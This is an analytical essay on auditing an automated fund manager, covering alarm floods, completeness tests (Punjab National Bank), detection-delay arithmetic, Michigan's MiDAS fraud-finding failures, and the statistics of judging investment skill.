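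The researchers planted errors in the data to test how well the models detected them. The models did better when the researchers simulated auditors who investigated and corrected each error before the next prediction. An error left in the data becomes part of the model's baseline for normal data and can hide later errors. A prompt test therefore loses some of its value if nobody acts on it promptly. The researchers similarly concluded that testing all the data can give better results than older methods, but only if auditors change how they work.

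Planted errors are an imperfect guide to real ones because researchers choose their size and frequency. The problem is greater for an automated manager because a health care provider's need for supplies is fairly regular, while a fund may have good reasons to trade unusually on an unusual day. The statistical layer would then raise most of its alarms when auditors were least able to tell a fault from a sensible response to the market.

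### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose an automated manager makes 100,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are faulty. A test catches 90% of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the sound ones. This sounds like a good test, but the 0.5% applies to a much larger number:

| | Faulty decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in a day | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
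| Not flagged | 1 | about 99,490 | about 99,491 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are genuine. If an auditor needs ten minutes to check each one, a day's alarms take about 85 hours, so the department needs eleven full-time auditors to find nine faults. If it has time for only 50 alarms and picks them at random, it will find a little under one fault a day, or about 9% of all faults, even though the test catches 90% of them.

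Alles and colleagues identified preventing such alarm floods as a critical task at Siemens. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* also treats them as a critical obstacle to adopting continuous auditing and says they can incapacitate an internal audit department.

The auditors' workload depends on the number of decisions. With the same test and the same share of faults, a manager that makes one decision a minute would cause about seven false alarms a day and one genuine alarm about every eight days. One auditor could check them all in just over an hour a day. But the proportion of genuine alarms would be just as low, and after a week of false ones the auditor might not check the next very carefully.

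The test could wrongly flag no more than about one sound decision in 11,000, instead of one in 200, if half of its alarms were to be genuine at 100,000 decisions a day. Fixed rules can achieve this if their data are correct, because they check definite conditions, such as whether a holding is above 5%. Statistical tests for unusual behaviour are much less likely to achieve it. Auditors can reduce false alarms by making these tests less sensitive, but the tests will then miss more genuine faults.

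Another option is to run a second test on the flagged decisions. If it kept 90% of the genuine alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 8 genuine and 25 false alarms would remain. One auditor could investigate these in less than six hours, but the two tests together would miss about two faults a day instead of one. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same wrong price, the second will probably repeat the first one's false alarm.

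Researchers have proposed more elaborate versions of this idea. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* mentions information fusion, which combines the results of several tests, and belief functions, which weigh uncertain evidence mathematically.

At Siemens, Alles and colleagues arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent them to people according to their roles. In a fund, a broken price feed might set off 400 alarms about individual holdings, and a hierarchical system could present them as one alarm about the feed. But an auditor who dismissed all 400 together might also dismiss a genuine breach among them, so the system should rerun the tests once the feed is working. If the less serious alarms go only to management, the auditors would miss faults that look minor one at a time.

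### The messages that Punjab National Bank's auditors did not have

Auditors can at least investigate an alarm flood, but even a perfect test will miss a transaction that never enters the data they receive.

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a branch in Mumbai. It later raised the figure to more than $2 billion. Employees had issued letters of undertaking for companies linked to two jewellers. These letters guarantee that a bank will repay a loan if its customer doesn't, and foreign branches of other Indian banks relied on them to lend money.

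The employees sent the guarantees over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange messages about payments and other transactions. They did not enter the guarantees in the core banking system, the bank's main record of accounts and transactions. At this bank the two systems had no automatic link, so a message could go out without a matching entry.

Many Indian bank branches have concurrent audits, in which auditors check transactions as they occur or as soon as possible afterwards. The Mumbai branch had one, but the guarantees were not recorded in the core banking system, so auditors who started from that system could not find them, however quickly they worked. Loans under new guarantees helped repay those under old ones, so for years lenders had no defaults to complain about. The fraud began in 2011 and came to light in January 2018, when the companies requested more guarantees, a different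 employee asked them for full cash security, and they replied that they had never needed to provide it before.

The regulator, the Reserve Bank of India, said on 20 February 2018 that it had confidentially warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. It then told banks to link SWIFT to their core systems by the end of April 2018.

Auditors could have exposed the fraud much earlier by starting from the list of outgoing SWIFT messages and looking for a matching entry for each one in the core system, rather than starting from the entries. Auditors call this a test of completeness. It requires a second source of data that the people who make the entries do not control. The auditors could also have asked the foreign branches which guarantees they held.

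AT&T's separate workstation would also have missed transactions that weren't recorded in the core banking system if all its reports had come from that system. A separate machine protects the tests from tampering, but it can't detect transactions missing from its source. A fund's auditors therefore need a list of every way the automated manager, or anyone using its accounts, can send an order. If a trader can still telephone a broker, the audit has to include the broker's records.

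### From forecast to settlement

Each stage of an automated manager's trade suits a different audit technique. The manager reads prices and other data, forecasts returns, decides how much to buy or sell, and checks the order against its limits. The order then goes to a broker, who carries it out. At settlement, the shares and money change hands, and the custodian, the bank that holds the fund's securities, updates its records.

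| Stage | Suitable technique | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Separate layer with its own source of prices | Old, missing or altered prices | Errors that both sources share |
| Forecast | Snapshot | Wrong inputs or the wrong version of the model | A poor forecast from correct inputs |
| Order size and limits | Parallel simulation and a fictitious portfolio | Calculation errors and inactive limits | Wrong data that both calculations use |
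| Order to the broker | Embedded module and audit review file | Orders that meet the auditors' conditions | Orders that take another route |
| Execution and settlement | Separate layer with the broker's and custodian's records | Unrecorded trades and wrong quantities | Accounts that the auditors do not know about |

An undetected fault at one stage can make the tests at later stages useless. Suppose a fund with a $10 billion portfolio and a 5% limit on any one holding owns 40 million shares in a mining company. The share price has risen to $13, but the manager's data feed is stuck at $11. The manager values the holding at $440 million, or 4.4% of the portfolio, instead of $520 million, or about 5.2%. The embedded module writes nothing to the review file because 4.4% is below its 4.5% threshold. The parallel simulation uses the same price and gets the same result. The dummy portfolio test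 also passes, because the manager applies the limit correctly to the figures it receives. Auditors discover that the fund is over the limit only if they compare the feed with another source of prices.

An independent price is therefore probably more useful to the auditors than another test on the manager's own data. Independent prices for listed shares are also cheap, since many firms sell them. For a stake in an unlisted company or a pipeline, the auditors may only be able to get a second estimate of its value.

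These techniques help least with the forecast. Auditors can show that the manager used the approved model and that its data were complete. To judge whether the model forecasts well, they need many accumulated results rather than one snapshot, because a single forecast can turn out right or wrong whether it was good or bad.

The custodian's settlement records are some of the best evidence because they come from outside the fund, but shares commonly settle one or two business days after the trade. The broker's confirmation usually arrives within seconds. Auditors who receive their own copy directly from the broker can match it to the manager's order immediately, and later check the custodian's records for trades made through brokers they did not know about.

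## How much harm builds up before the report arrives

If a fault costs a fund a little money on every trade, the loss grows the longer the fault runs, which is the first argument against late audits. The loss that builds up before a report arrives depends on how often auditors come, how likely they are to find the fault, and how long they take to publish. Whether the harm can still be repaired after a late report depends on what the automated manager did with the money.

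### From the fault to the report

Take an audit office that audits a fund once every T months, and a fault that starts on a random day. On average the fault runs for half an interval, T/2, before the audited period ends. The auditors then find it with probability p. If they miss it, it runs for another whole interval before they get their next chance. A share 1 − p of all faults survives one audit, (1 − p)² survives two, and so on. These shares add up to (1 − p)/p, which is the average number of audits that miss a fault. Once the auditors have found it, the report still appears only after the reporting lag, D. The average detection delay is therefore:

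T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p + D

This is correct only if the fault runs until the report appears and nobody else notices it first. The fault must also be equally likely to start on any day, and each audit must have the same chance of finding it, even if earlier audits missed it. Real faults can break these conditions. If a fund installs new software every January, just after its year end, a fault in the software runs for almost a full year before the next year end. A fault that starts in late December leaves few traces in that year's trades, so the first audit will probably miss it.

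Suppose a $1 trillion fund's automated manager moves 1% of the assets, or $10 billion, each trading day, and a fault wastes 0.1% of what it moves. This costs $10 million a day, or about $2.5 billion over a year of 250 trading days. That is only 0.25% of the fund, too little to stand out among ordinary market movements, so it's plausible that nobody would notice without a test.

| Interval (T) | Chance of finding the fault (p) | Reporting lag (D) | Average delay | Average loss |
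|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 6 months | 12 months | $2.5 billion |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 month | 7 months | $1.5 billion |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 6 months | 24 months | $5 billion |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1 month | 19 months | $4 billion |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 6 months | 120 months | $25 billion |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 1 month | 115 months | $24 billion |
| 1 trading day | 0.5 | 1 trading day | 2.5 trading days | $25 million |

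Cutting the reporting lag from six months to one reduces the loss by 42% if every audit finds the fault, but by only 4% if one audit in ten does. With a yearly audit and a six-month lag, missed audits account for more than half of the delay when the chance that an audit finds the fault is below 50%. An audit office with a detection rate that low would do better to improve its tests than to publish faster.

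Some delays are also much longer than the average. If p is 0.5, one fault in eight goes undetected through three yearly audits. A typical fault that auditors found at the fourth audit would cost the fund about $10 billion.

The daily test's $25 million is the least reliable figure in the table. It assumes that a test with a 50% chance of finding a fault today has another 50% chance tomorrow, which might be true of a test that draws a new random sample each day. A fixed rule usually catches a fault at once or never. Suppose a set of daily rules catches half of all faults immediately and can't detect the other half, which run until the yearly audit finds them, with a 50% chance per audit and a six-month lag. The detectable faults cost $15 million each and the others $5 billion each, so the average is about $2.5 billion, a hundred times the table's figure. Daily testing still halves the average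 loss compared with the yearly audit alone. But nearly all the remaining loss comes from faults that the daily rules don't cover, and running the rules every minute wouldn't reduce it.

### When the loss is not the same every day

A yearly audit is good enough for mistakes that cost little to reverse, even after a long time. For example, if the manager charges a fee to the wrong portfolio within the same fund, an accountant can move the money back two years later for about the same cost as on the next day.

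Other faults compound. A manager might judge its own strategies using slightly wrong prices, and move more money each day into the strategy that looks best. If this costs $1 million on the first day and the daily cost grows by 1% each trading day, the fund loses about $2.5 million in the first two and a half days, $1.1 billion in 12 months and $14 billion in 24 months. Doubling the delay from one year to two multiplies the loss by thirteen. (Some faults are far faster and can destroy a firm within an hour, before a daily test has even run.)

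When a fault compounds, the average delay is also a poor guide to the average loss. If a yearly audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault, each extra year of delay is half as likely as the one before but multiplies the total loss by about twelve. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from unlikely cases in which several audits in a row miss the fault. Only the size of the fund, or somebody noticing the losses, limits the expected loss.

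When a decision becomes irreversible after a certain point, an audit can prevent the harm only by reporting before then. Suppose the manager relies on a bad forecast of metal prices and orders one of the fund's smelters to close. For the first few weeks, the fund can cancel the order cheaply. After perhaps 60 days, the workers have found other jobs, the furnaces are cold and reopening would cost more than the plant is worth. A warning on day 50 would save the smelter. A warning on day 70 would be as late for that smelter as one on day 700, but it would give the manager less time to close other plants.

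Some decisions can cause lasting harm immediately. If the manager sells a $1 billion stake in an unlisted company for $800 million, the fund loses $200 million when it signs the contract, and the buyer has no reason to sell the stake back at that price. Even a continuous audit would catch this sale too late, so only a pre-audit could prevent the loss. A fund makes few enough such sales for people to review each one.

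The premise that much of the harm cannot be undone is therefore true only of some decisions. For the decisions where it is most clearly true, continuous auditing may have little advantage over a yearly audit.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An automated benefits system in the US state of Michigan caused several of these kinds of harm. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. MiDAS made decisions about money and carried them out, often without a person approving each one. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and it didn't manage investments.

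The process began when MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, according to the December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, due in 10 days, or 14 by paper mail. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded intentional fraud. It also recorded fraud if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The software could not establish intent. It then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

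The court wrote this account while deciding pretrial motions. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). That ruling concerned the supervisors' liability and did not dispute how the software worked.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the claimant had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that investigators had also worked on. The fraud allegations from this period involved 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The better-known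 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic decisions, which the Associated Press (2017) reported.

According to the agency, most of the claimants whose cases were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. On that account, MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment and then added an accusation and a penalty that the evidence did not support.

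Refunds repaired some of the harm. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its finding void that September and later returned his money. The court ruled that he and others could also sue for damages because the existing remedies were inadequate for what they alleged.

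A refund could do less for Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants in the federal case. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from her. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016 with the agency's claim among her debts, and the court granted her a discharge before the agency issued a new decision in her case in about February 2017.

Michigan's Office of the Auditor General released its report on the system, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, on 5 February 2016. This was about 28 months after MiDAS started and six months after the agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director ordered the shutdown because her staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The auditors may already have been asking questions by then.

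Outsiders had also seen parts of the problem earlier. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them on appeal, against 21% of the agency's other decisions. They also found that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. But a judge who overturned a finding learned only of that mistake and had no particular reason to count the others.

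The yearly accounts also contained a clue, since penalties and interest in one of the agency's funds grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016 (Michigan Public, 2016). A financial auditor could have confirmed that balance without checking whether people owed the money. The legislature used $10 million of that money to help balance the state budget.

### What three hundred cases would have shown

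If the error rate was already 85% in January 2014, auditors who checked a random sample of 300 automatic fraud decisions drawn that month would have found about 255 wrong, and almost certainly between 240 and 270. Even a random sample of ten would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least five wrong decisions. At two hours a case, four auditors could have checked all 300 in about a month.

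If the auditors had reported at the end of March 2014 and the agency had stopped making automatic decisions at once, it would have avoided about 29,000 of them, about 25,000 of which were wrong. This assumes that MiDAS worked at an even pace. The pace was probably uneven, because MiDAS also searched claims going back another six years, as a lawyer for the state told a court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. If the agency worked through most of those old claims in the first few months, an early test would have prevented fewer decisions.

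The same sample might also have shown almost nothing wrong, depending on what the auditors checked. The agency had written the rules that MiDAS followed, including the one that treated silence as fraud, so auditors who checked whether the software applied those rules correctly would probably have passed most of the 300 cases. They needed to ask whether each file contained evidence that the claimant had meant to deceive. Two officials did look into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and one testified that they "did not find that to be the case". In the formula, p could have been close to 0 for the first question and close to 1 for the second, with the same cases and the same amount of work.

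A sample would also have pointed to a cause of errors in cases that staff had handled. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 47.5% of the 14,454 staff-handled cases reviewed by then had been reversed, and that this averaging caused 72% of the reversals. In a sample of 300 such cases, about 100 would have had the same error.

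### How long the waits are in practice

Assuming a 12-month interval is optimistic for performance audits. Michigan's auditors completed 38 performance audits across the state government in the 2015 fiscal year (Michigan Office of the Auditor General testimony, 2016) and 17 in 2025 (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, *2025 OAG Annual Report*, 2025). They audited the unemployment agency fairly often, but usually examined a different part of its work. The follow-up report to an April 2016 audit of how the agency served claimants came out in February 2020 (Michigan Building Trades, *Hello?*, 2020).

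The reporting lag can also be longer than six months. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2025) dated its audit of the state's federal funds 27 June 2025, almost nine months after the end of the financial year it covered. With a four-year interval and a nine-month lag, the average delay is 33 months if the auditors always find the fault and 81 months if each audit has a 50% chance of finding it. The example fund would lose about $7 billion in the first case and $17 billion in the second.

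A later audit of the unemployment agency came after a similar delay. In December 2023, auditors reported that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). By then, the earliest of those payments were almost four years old. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) replied that many of the shortcomings had first appeared in an outside report in November 2020, three years before the audit.

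The formula also counts harm only up to the report, but harm continues until the problem is fixed. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but could still collect the resulting debts. On 11 January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to halt those collections unless staff had reviewed and confirmed the case (Associated Press, 2017). That was 11 months after the Auditor General's report.

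Some repairs take much longer. In its report for the 2025 fiscal year, the Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) criticised the state's records of who was eligible for a federally funded child care programme. It was the 21st consecutive year that the auditors had reported this problem. If the example fund ignored its auditors for as long, the fault would cost it more than $50 billion, and finding the fault sooner would make almost no difference to that total.

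## Why more frequent checks do not reveal poor investment judgment sooner

Michigan's auditors could have recognised a wrong fraud finding from one claimant's file, but auditors can rarely tell from a single investment whether the manager's judgment was poor. They need many results to tell bad judgment from bad luck, and they don't get more results by checking the same ones more often.

### Broken rules and bad bets

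A breach of the mandate is visible in the transaction itself. A purchase that takes a holding over its cap is a breach even if the shares later double in price, and tests built into the fund's systems can detect it within seconds. An auditor can also find some poor decisions in the records of a single purchase, such as when the manager overlooked a company's debts or confused pounds with kilograms in a mine's output.

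Poor judgment means forecasting badly despite following the rules and using the right data. Suppose the shares a manager buys beat the market 49% of the time, while choosing by coin toss would give 50%. Out of 100 purchases, the manager would typically have 39 to 59 successes, and the coin toss would typically give 40 to 60. If this small difference cost a $1 trillion fund 1% a year, the fund would lose $10 billion annually.

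### What daily prices add to yearly ones

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved that more frequent observation helps to measure an investment's risk but not its average return. The reason is simple arithmetic. To find how fast a fund grew over a year, an auditor needs its value at the start and at the end. The 250 daily changes in between add up to the same total as the 12 monthly changes, so they give the same average. (Merton uses logarithmic returns, which add up exactly.)

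One year's growth is an unreliable guide to the average growth the manager's decisions would produce. The usual measure of this unreliability is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For an average return, it equals the yearly volatility (the typical size of the swings around the average) divided by the square root of the number of years. With a volatility of 10%, the standard error is 10 percentage points after one year, 5 points after four years and 1 point after 100 years.

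Volatility is much easier to estimate, because every daily movement adds evidence about how large the movements are. The table shows the standard errors after one year for a fund with 10% volatility.

| Prices observed | Observations | Standard error of the average return | Standard error of the volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 10 points | about 2 points |
| Weekly | 52 | 10 points | about 1 point |
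| Daily | 250 | 10 points | about 0.45 points |

Merton calculates that, over any given period, an estimate of the variance (the square of the volatility) from annual data has a standard error about 19 times as large as one from daily data. But at very short intervals, auditors don't know exactly when each share last traded, and this timing error eventually outweighs the benefit of more frequent data.

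Continuous auditing works well for checking whether a manager stays within its mandate's risk limits. If the mandate allows 10% volatility and the manager runs the fund at 15%, a month of daily prices is usually enough to reveal the breach. But this works only if the risk shows up in daily price movements. A manager that sells insurance against a market crash collects small, steady premiums and shows low volatility until the crash comes.

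Merton's data show that even a long record gives only a rough estimate of average returns. From 1926 to 1978, American shares earned on average about 8% a year more than short-term government debt, with a volatility of about 20%. The standard error after 52 years was almost 3 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly have been between 2.5% and 14%. Merton compared three models, which put the average at about 8%, 10% and 12%, and thought the recorded returns were unlikely to rule out any of them.

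### Sixteen years for a good manager

Auditors of a fund are more interested in the manager's excess return than in the market as a whole. The excess return is the manager's return minus that of a benchmark such as a share index. Subtracting the benchmark removes the market movements that affect both, so the excess return is usually less volatile than the fund's return. The information ratio is the average yearly excess return divided by its yearly volatility. A manager that beats its benchmark by an average of 2% a year, with an excess return volatility of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5.

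To judge whether such a record could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its standard error. The result is called t, and a common rule is to take it seriously once it reaches about 2, because luck alone produces a t that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Since the standard error is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years,

t = average excess return ÷ (volatility ÷ √years) = IR × √years

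t reaches 2 after 16 years with a ratio of 0.5 and after 64 years with a ratio of 0.25. The same waits apply to managers that lose to the benchmark, whose ratios are negative. These estimates are optimistic, because t equals 2 only on average after 16 years. Luck will leave about half of managers with a ratio of 0.5 below 2 at that point, and auditors who wanted an 80% chance of recognising one would have to wait about 32 years.

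Most managers have a ratio close to zero. A ratio of 0.5 over five years or more is exceptional, according to Uthaisaad's *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*, the documentation for software based on a 2003 paper by Philips, Yashchin and Stein on their method for monitoring investment managers.

The $1 trillion fund whose faulty manager wasted 0.1% of every trade lost 0.25% of its assets a year. If its excess return had a volatility of only 1%, auditors who looked only at returns would need 64 years to notice. They could find this fault much faster by comparing the price of each trade with the market price at that moment. If those differences normally varied by about 0.5%, about 100 independent trades would be enough for a t of 2, and a manager that trades every minute makes 100 trades in less than two hours. This comparison works because it excludes later price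 changes, so it can't show whether the manager should have bought the shares at all.

### The objection that a fast manager makes many bets

Sixteen years seems absurdly long for a manager that makes more decisions in a day than a board makes in a decade. Surely it produces evidence faster? It can, and the economist Richard Grinold published an approximation in 1989 that shows by how much:

IR = skill per bet × √(independent bets a year)

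Skill here is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens, from 0 for useless forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, a manager with a skill of 0.02 is right 51% of the time. CFA Institute, which trains investment professionals, still teaches the approximation along with its practical limitations.

| Independent bets a year | Information ratio with a skill of 0.02 | Time until t = 2 |
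|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 year |
| 525,600 (one a minute) | 14.5 | 7 days |

In each case, the auditors need the results of 10,000 bets. This is consistent with Merton, because making more bets raises the manager's information ratio and so shortens the record that auditors need, while checking the same bets more often leaves the ratio unchanged.

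If an automated manager made an independent bet every minute and learned the result promptly, auditors could judge its skill within weeks, and a yearly performance audit would be needlessly slow. Some trading firms come fairly close. They buy and sell within seconds, hold very little overnight and know each evening what they earned. But such strategies can usually invest only a small part of a very large fund's capital.

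### Ten thousand bets that are really a hundred

Separate decisions aren't necessarily independent bets. A manager that splits one purchase into 10,000 small orders has still made one bet. Purchases of different companies can also succeed or fail together if they all rest on the same forecast, such as a rise in metal prices.

Very slight connections are enough to matter. If N bets of equal size all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

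N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent bets. With 10,000 bets and a correlation of just 0.01, the result is 99. The manager in the table would then need about 100 years instead of one. Making more bets would hardly help, since the result can never exceed 100 at that correlation. An auditor who compared any two of these bets would probably see no connection between them.

In *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, Polakow and Gebbie (2018) analysed more than four years of daily prices for 41 of the most heavily traded shares in Johannesburg and found no more than eight independent patterns of movement. Gold miners moved together, as did banks. Adding government bonds raised the number to nine, and adding 13 foreign investments raised it to 13. If a manager had only eight independent bets instead of 41, auditors would need a record about five times as long to assess the manager's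 judgment with the same confidence.

The count depends on a rough statistical rule and may be too pessimistic for some managers. A manager that buys one gold miner and sells another short is betting on the difference between them, so the effect of the gold price largely cancels out. Polakow and Gebbie point out that such a pair can add an independent bet, although it may still be correlated with the manager's other positions. They also doubt that skill extends to every new market a manager enters, since someone who understands South African industrial companies may know little about private companies in China.

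A manager's skill can vary from quarter to quarter, even when the manager makes thousands of well-separated bets. Qian and Hua (2004) showed in *Active Risk and Information Ratio* that the information ratio is then roughly the average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill. If quarterly skill averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the information ratio is 0.5 a quarter, or about 1 a year. Auditors would need four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. More bets would shorten this very little if most of the variation comes from the forecasts working better in some quarters than in others.

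Qian and Hua tested 60 computer-driven share strategies on quarterly data from 1987 to 2003. They used a standard risk model to set each strategy's excess-return volatility at 5% a year, but the actual volatility averaged 7.7% and was 13.1% in one case. For the same average gain, auditors need a track record 2.4 times as long when volatility is 7.7% instead of 5%.

A manager can also make more bets by accepting weaker evidence for each one, but *Quant 4.0* (2023), a review of automated investing, warns that this can reduce the manager's skill. If the number of bets doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 and skill halves to 0.01, the wait for a t of 2 rises from one year to two. Trading costs lengthen the wait further. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) found that these costs always lowered the information ratio in both types of portfolio it examined.

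### Factories

Factories are a poor test of investment judgment because a fund builds few of them and learns slowly whether they were good investments. Suppose the fund approves five a year and takes eight years to find out whether each was worth building. With a skill of 0.1, which means being right 55% of the time, auditors need 400 results for a t-statistic of 2, and these would take 80 years to accumulate after the first eight-year wait. Even with a skill of 0.3, or being right 65% of the time, they would need 45 results, which would take until about the 17th year.

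These figures still assume that the factories are independent bets. But the factories may depend on the same electricity prices, exchange rate and domestic demand, so one recession could make them all look like mistakes.

Revaluing the fund's factories every day would not produce more investment results, because a factory's value depends largely on forecasts of its sales and costs until it has operated for some years. If the automated manager supplies those forecasts, the auditors would be using its own judgment to test its judgment. Appraisers also tend to change their valuations gradually, which makes volatility look too low and the t-statistic too high, so the record would seem more conclusive than it was.

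### Looking until something turns up

Frequent checks can make matters worse by producing false findings. Suppose auditors calculate the t-statistic for a manager with no skill and raise an alarm if it is above 1.96 or below -1.96. If they check once, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If they check at the end of every year for ten years, each time using all the results so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With monthly checks over the same ten years, it is more than a third, and if the checks continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

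A stricter threshold can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below, say, 5%. In a study of repeated decisions in financial surveillance, Bock (2004) found that when this chance is capped, the chance of detecting a real change tends towards zero and the expected delay grows without limit, even if the cap is close to 100%. Auditors who expect to watch a manager for decades may therefore prefer to accept occasional false alarms and control how often they happen.

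### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, was first used to monitor industrial production. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2018) describes how it works. The method repeatedly compares how well the data fit two assumptions, that a change has happened and that it hasn't, and raises an alarm when the evidence for a change passes a threshold.

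Philips, Yashchin and Stein used it to detect when a good manager, with an information ratio of 0.5, has declined to a ratio of zero. In the software based on their paper, each month's excess return is divided by its recent monthly volatility to give a result, and the score changes as follows:

new score = old score − this month's result + 0.072, but never less than 0

The 0.072 is halfway between the monthly results expected from a good manager (0.144) and a bad one (0). This midpoint gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. If the volatility is 1% a month and the manager trails its benchmark by 0.8% in January and 1.2% in February, the score rises to 0.87 and then 2.14. If the manager then beats the benchmark by 0.5% in March, the score falls to 1.72, below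 the alarm threshold of 6.66.

Because the score can't fall below zero, a manager's good years don't build up credit that would hide a later decline. According to Uthaisaad, the chart takes 41 months on average to detect the decline, compared with 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. It also raises a false alarm about every 84 months for a manager that is still good.

The comparison with 16 years overstates the chart's advantage, because the chart allows far more false alarms. It raises alarms only about twice as often for a bad manager as for a good one, so if half of all managers were bad, about a third of the alarms would be false. By a standard approximation for such charts, auditors who accepted only one false alarm in 40 years would wait almost ten years on average to detect the decline.

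Under the same approximation, updating the chart every day would barely shorten the 41-month delay if auditors adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms 84 months apart. The score would change more often, but evidence about the average return would accumulate no faster, as Merton's result implies.

Investment firms still use these charts, with modest results. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) reports a test on fund managers' records from December 1993 to May 2020. The basic alarm was right 52.8% of the time. In almost half of cases, the manager's performance improved over the next three years. Accuracy rose to 59.5% when the firm added tests comparing each manager with others who invest in a similar way. These are the firm's own figures, and it says no independent party has evaluated its method. An alarm that is right 53% of the time may justify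 a closer look at the manager, but it would be a weak basis for a critical report to parliament.

### Betting against the manager

Another kind of test remains valid however often auditors look and whenever they decide to stop. The auditors start with an imaginary dollar and bet against a claim about the manager, on terms under which they can't expect to make money if the claim is true. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that, if the claim is true, the chance of their dollar ever growing to $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, they can stop and reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

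Suppose the auditors of Michigan's fraud system had tested the claim that no more than 10% of its findings were wrong. They would start with $1, draw cases at random, and multiply their money by 5 for every wrong finding and by 5/9 for every correct one. If exactly 10% of findings were wrong, the auditors would break even on average. Two wrong findings in a row would turn the $1 into $25, which is enough to reject the claim. With a true error rate of 85%, the first two findings would both be wrong 72% of the time.

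Suppose auditors test the claim that an automated manager's purchases beat the market at least half the time, when the true figure is 49%. For each purchase, they bet 2% of their money at even odds that it will fail to beat the market. This is the best fraction to bet if they know the true figure, but their money still grows by only about 0.02% per purchase on average. They need about 15,000 independent purchases to turn $1 into $20, which takes about 150 years at 100 purchases a year.

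The method solves the problem of repeated looks and would suit a continuous audit of rule breaches or data errors very well, but it does not make investment results more informative. It also shares the drawback that Bock described, because auditors who bet against a good manager for ten years will have lost most of their imaginary money by the time the manager declines. They could avoid this by starting a new bet every month, but they would then have to accept occasional false alarms, as with the cumulative-sum chart.

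### What performance auditors can judge after a year

A yearly performance audit comes too late to prevent a bad trade, and one year of returns is too little data to judge the manager's investment skill. If auditors judged each year separately and raised an alarm when the t-statistic fell below −2, they would have only about a 7% chance each year of catching a bad manager with an information ratio of −0.5. With a six-month reporting lag, the delay formula for yearly audits gives an average detection delay of about 15 years.

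The Kazakh government's assessment of Samruk-Kazyna's management, due by the end of March 2027, will face the same difficulty if it relies on recent returns. A stake the fund bought in January 2025 will have a 2.2-year record by then. If its excess return has a volatility of 10% a year, the standard error of its average annual excess return will be almost 7 percentage points. The assessors could still establish whether the fund considered alternatives, whether it overpaid compared with similar sales, and whether the directors understood what they approved.

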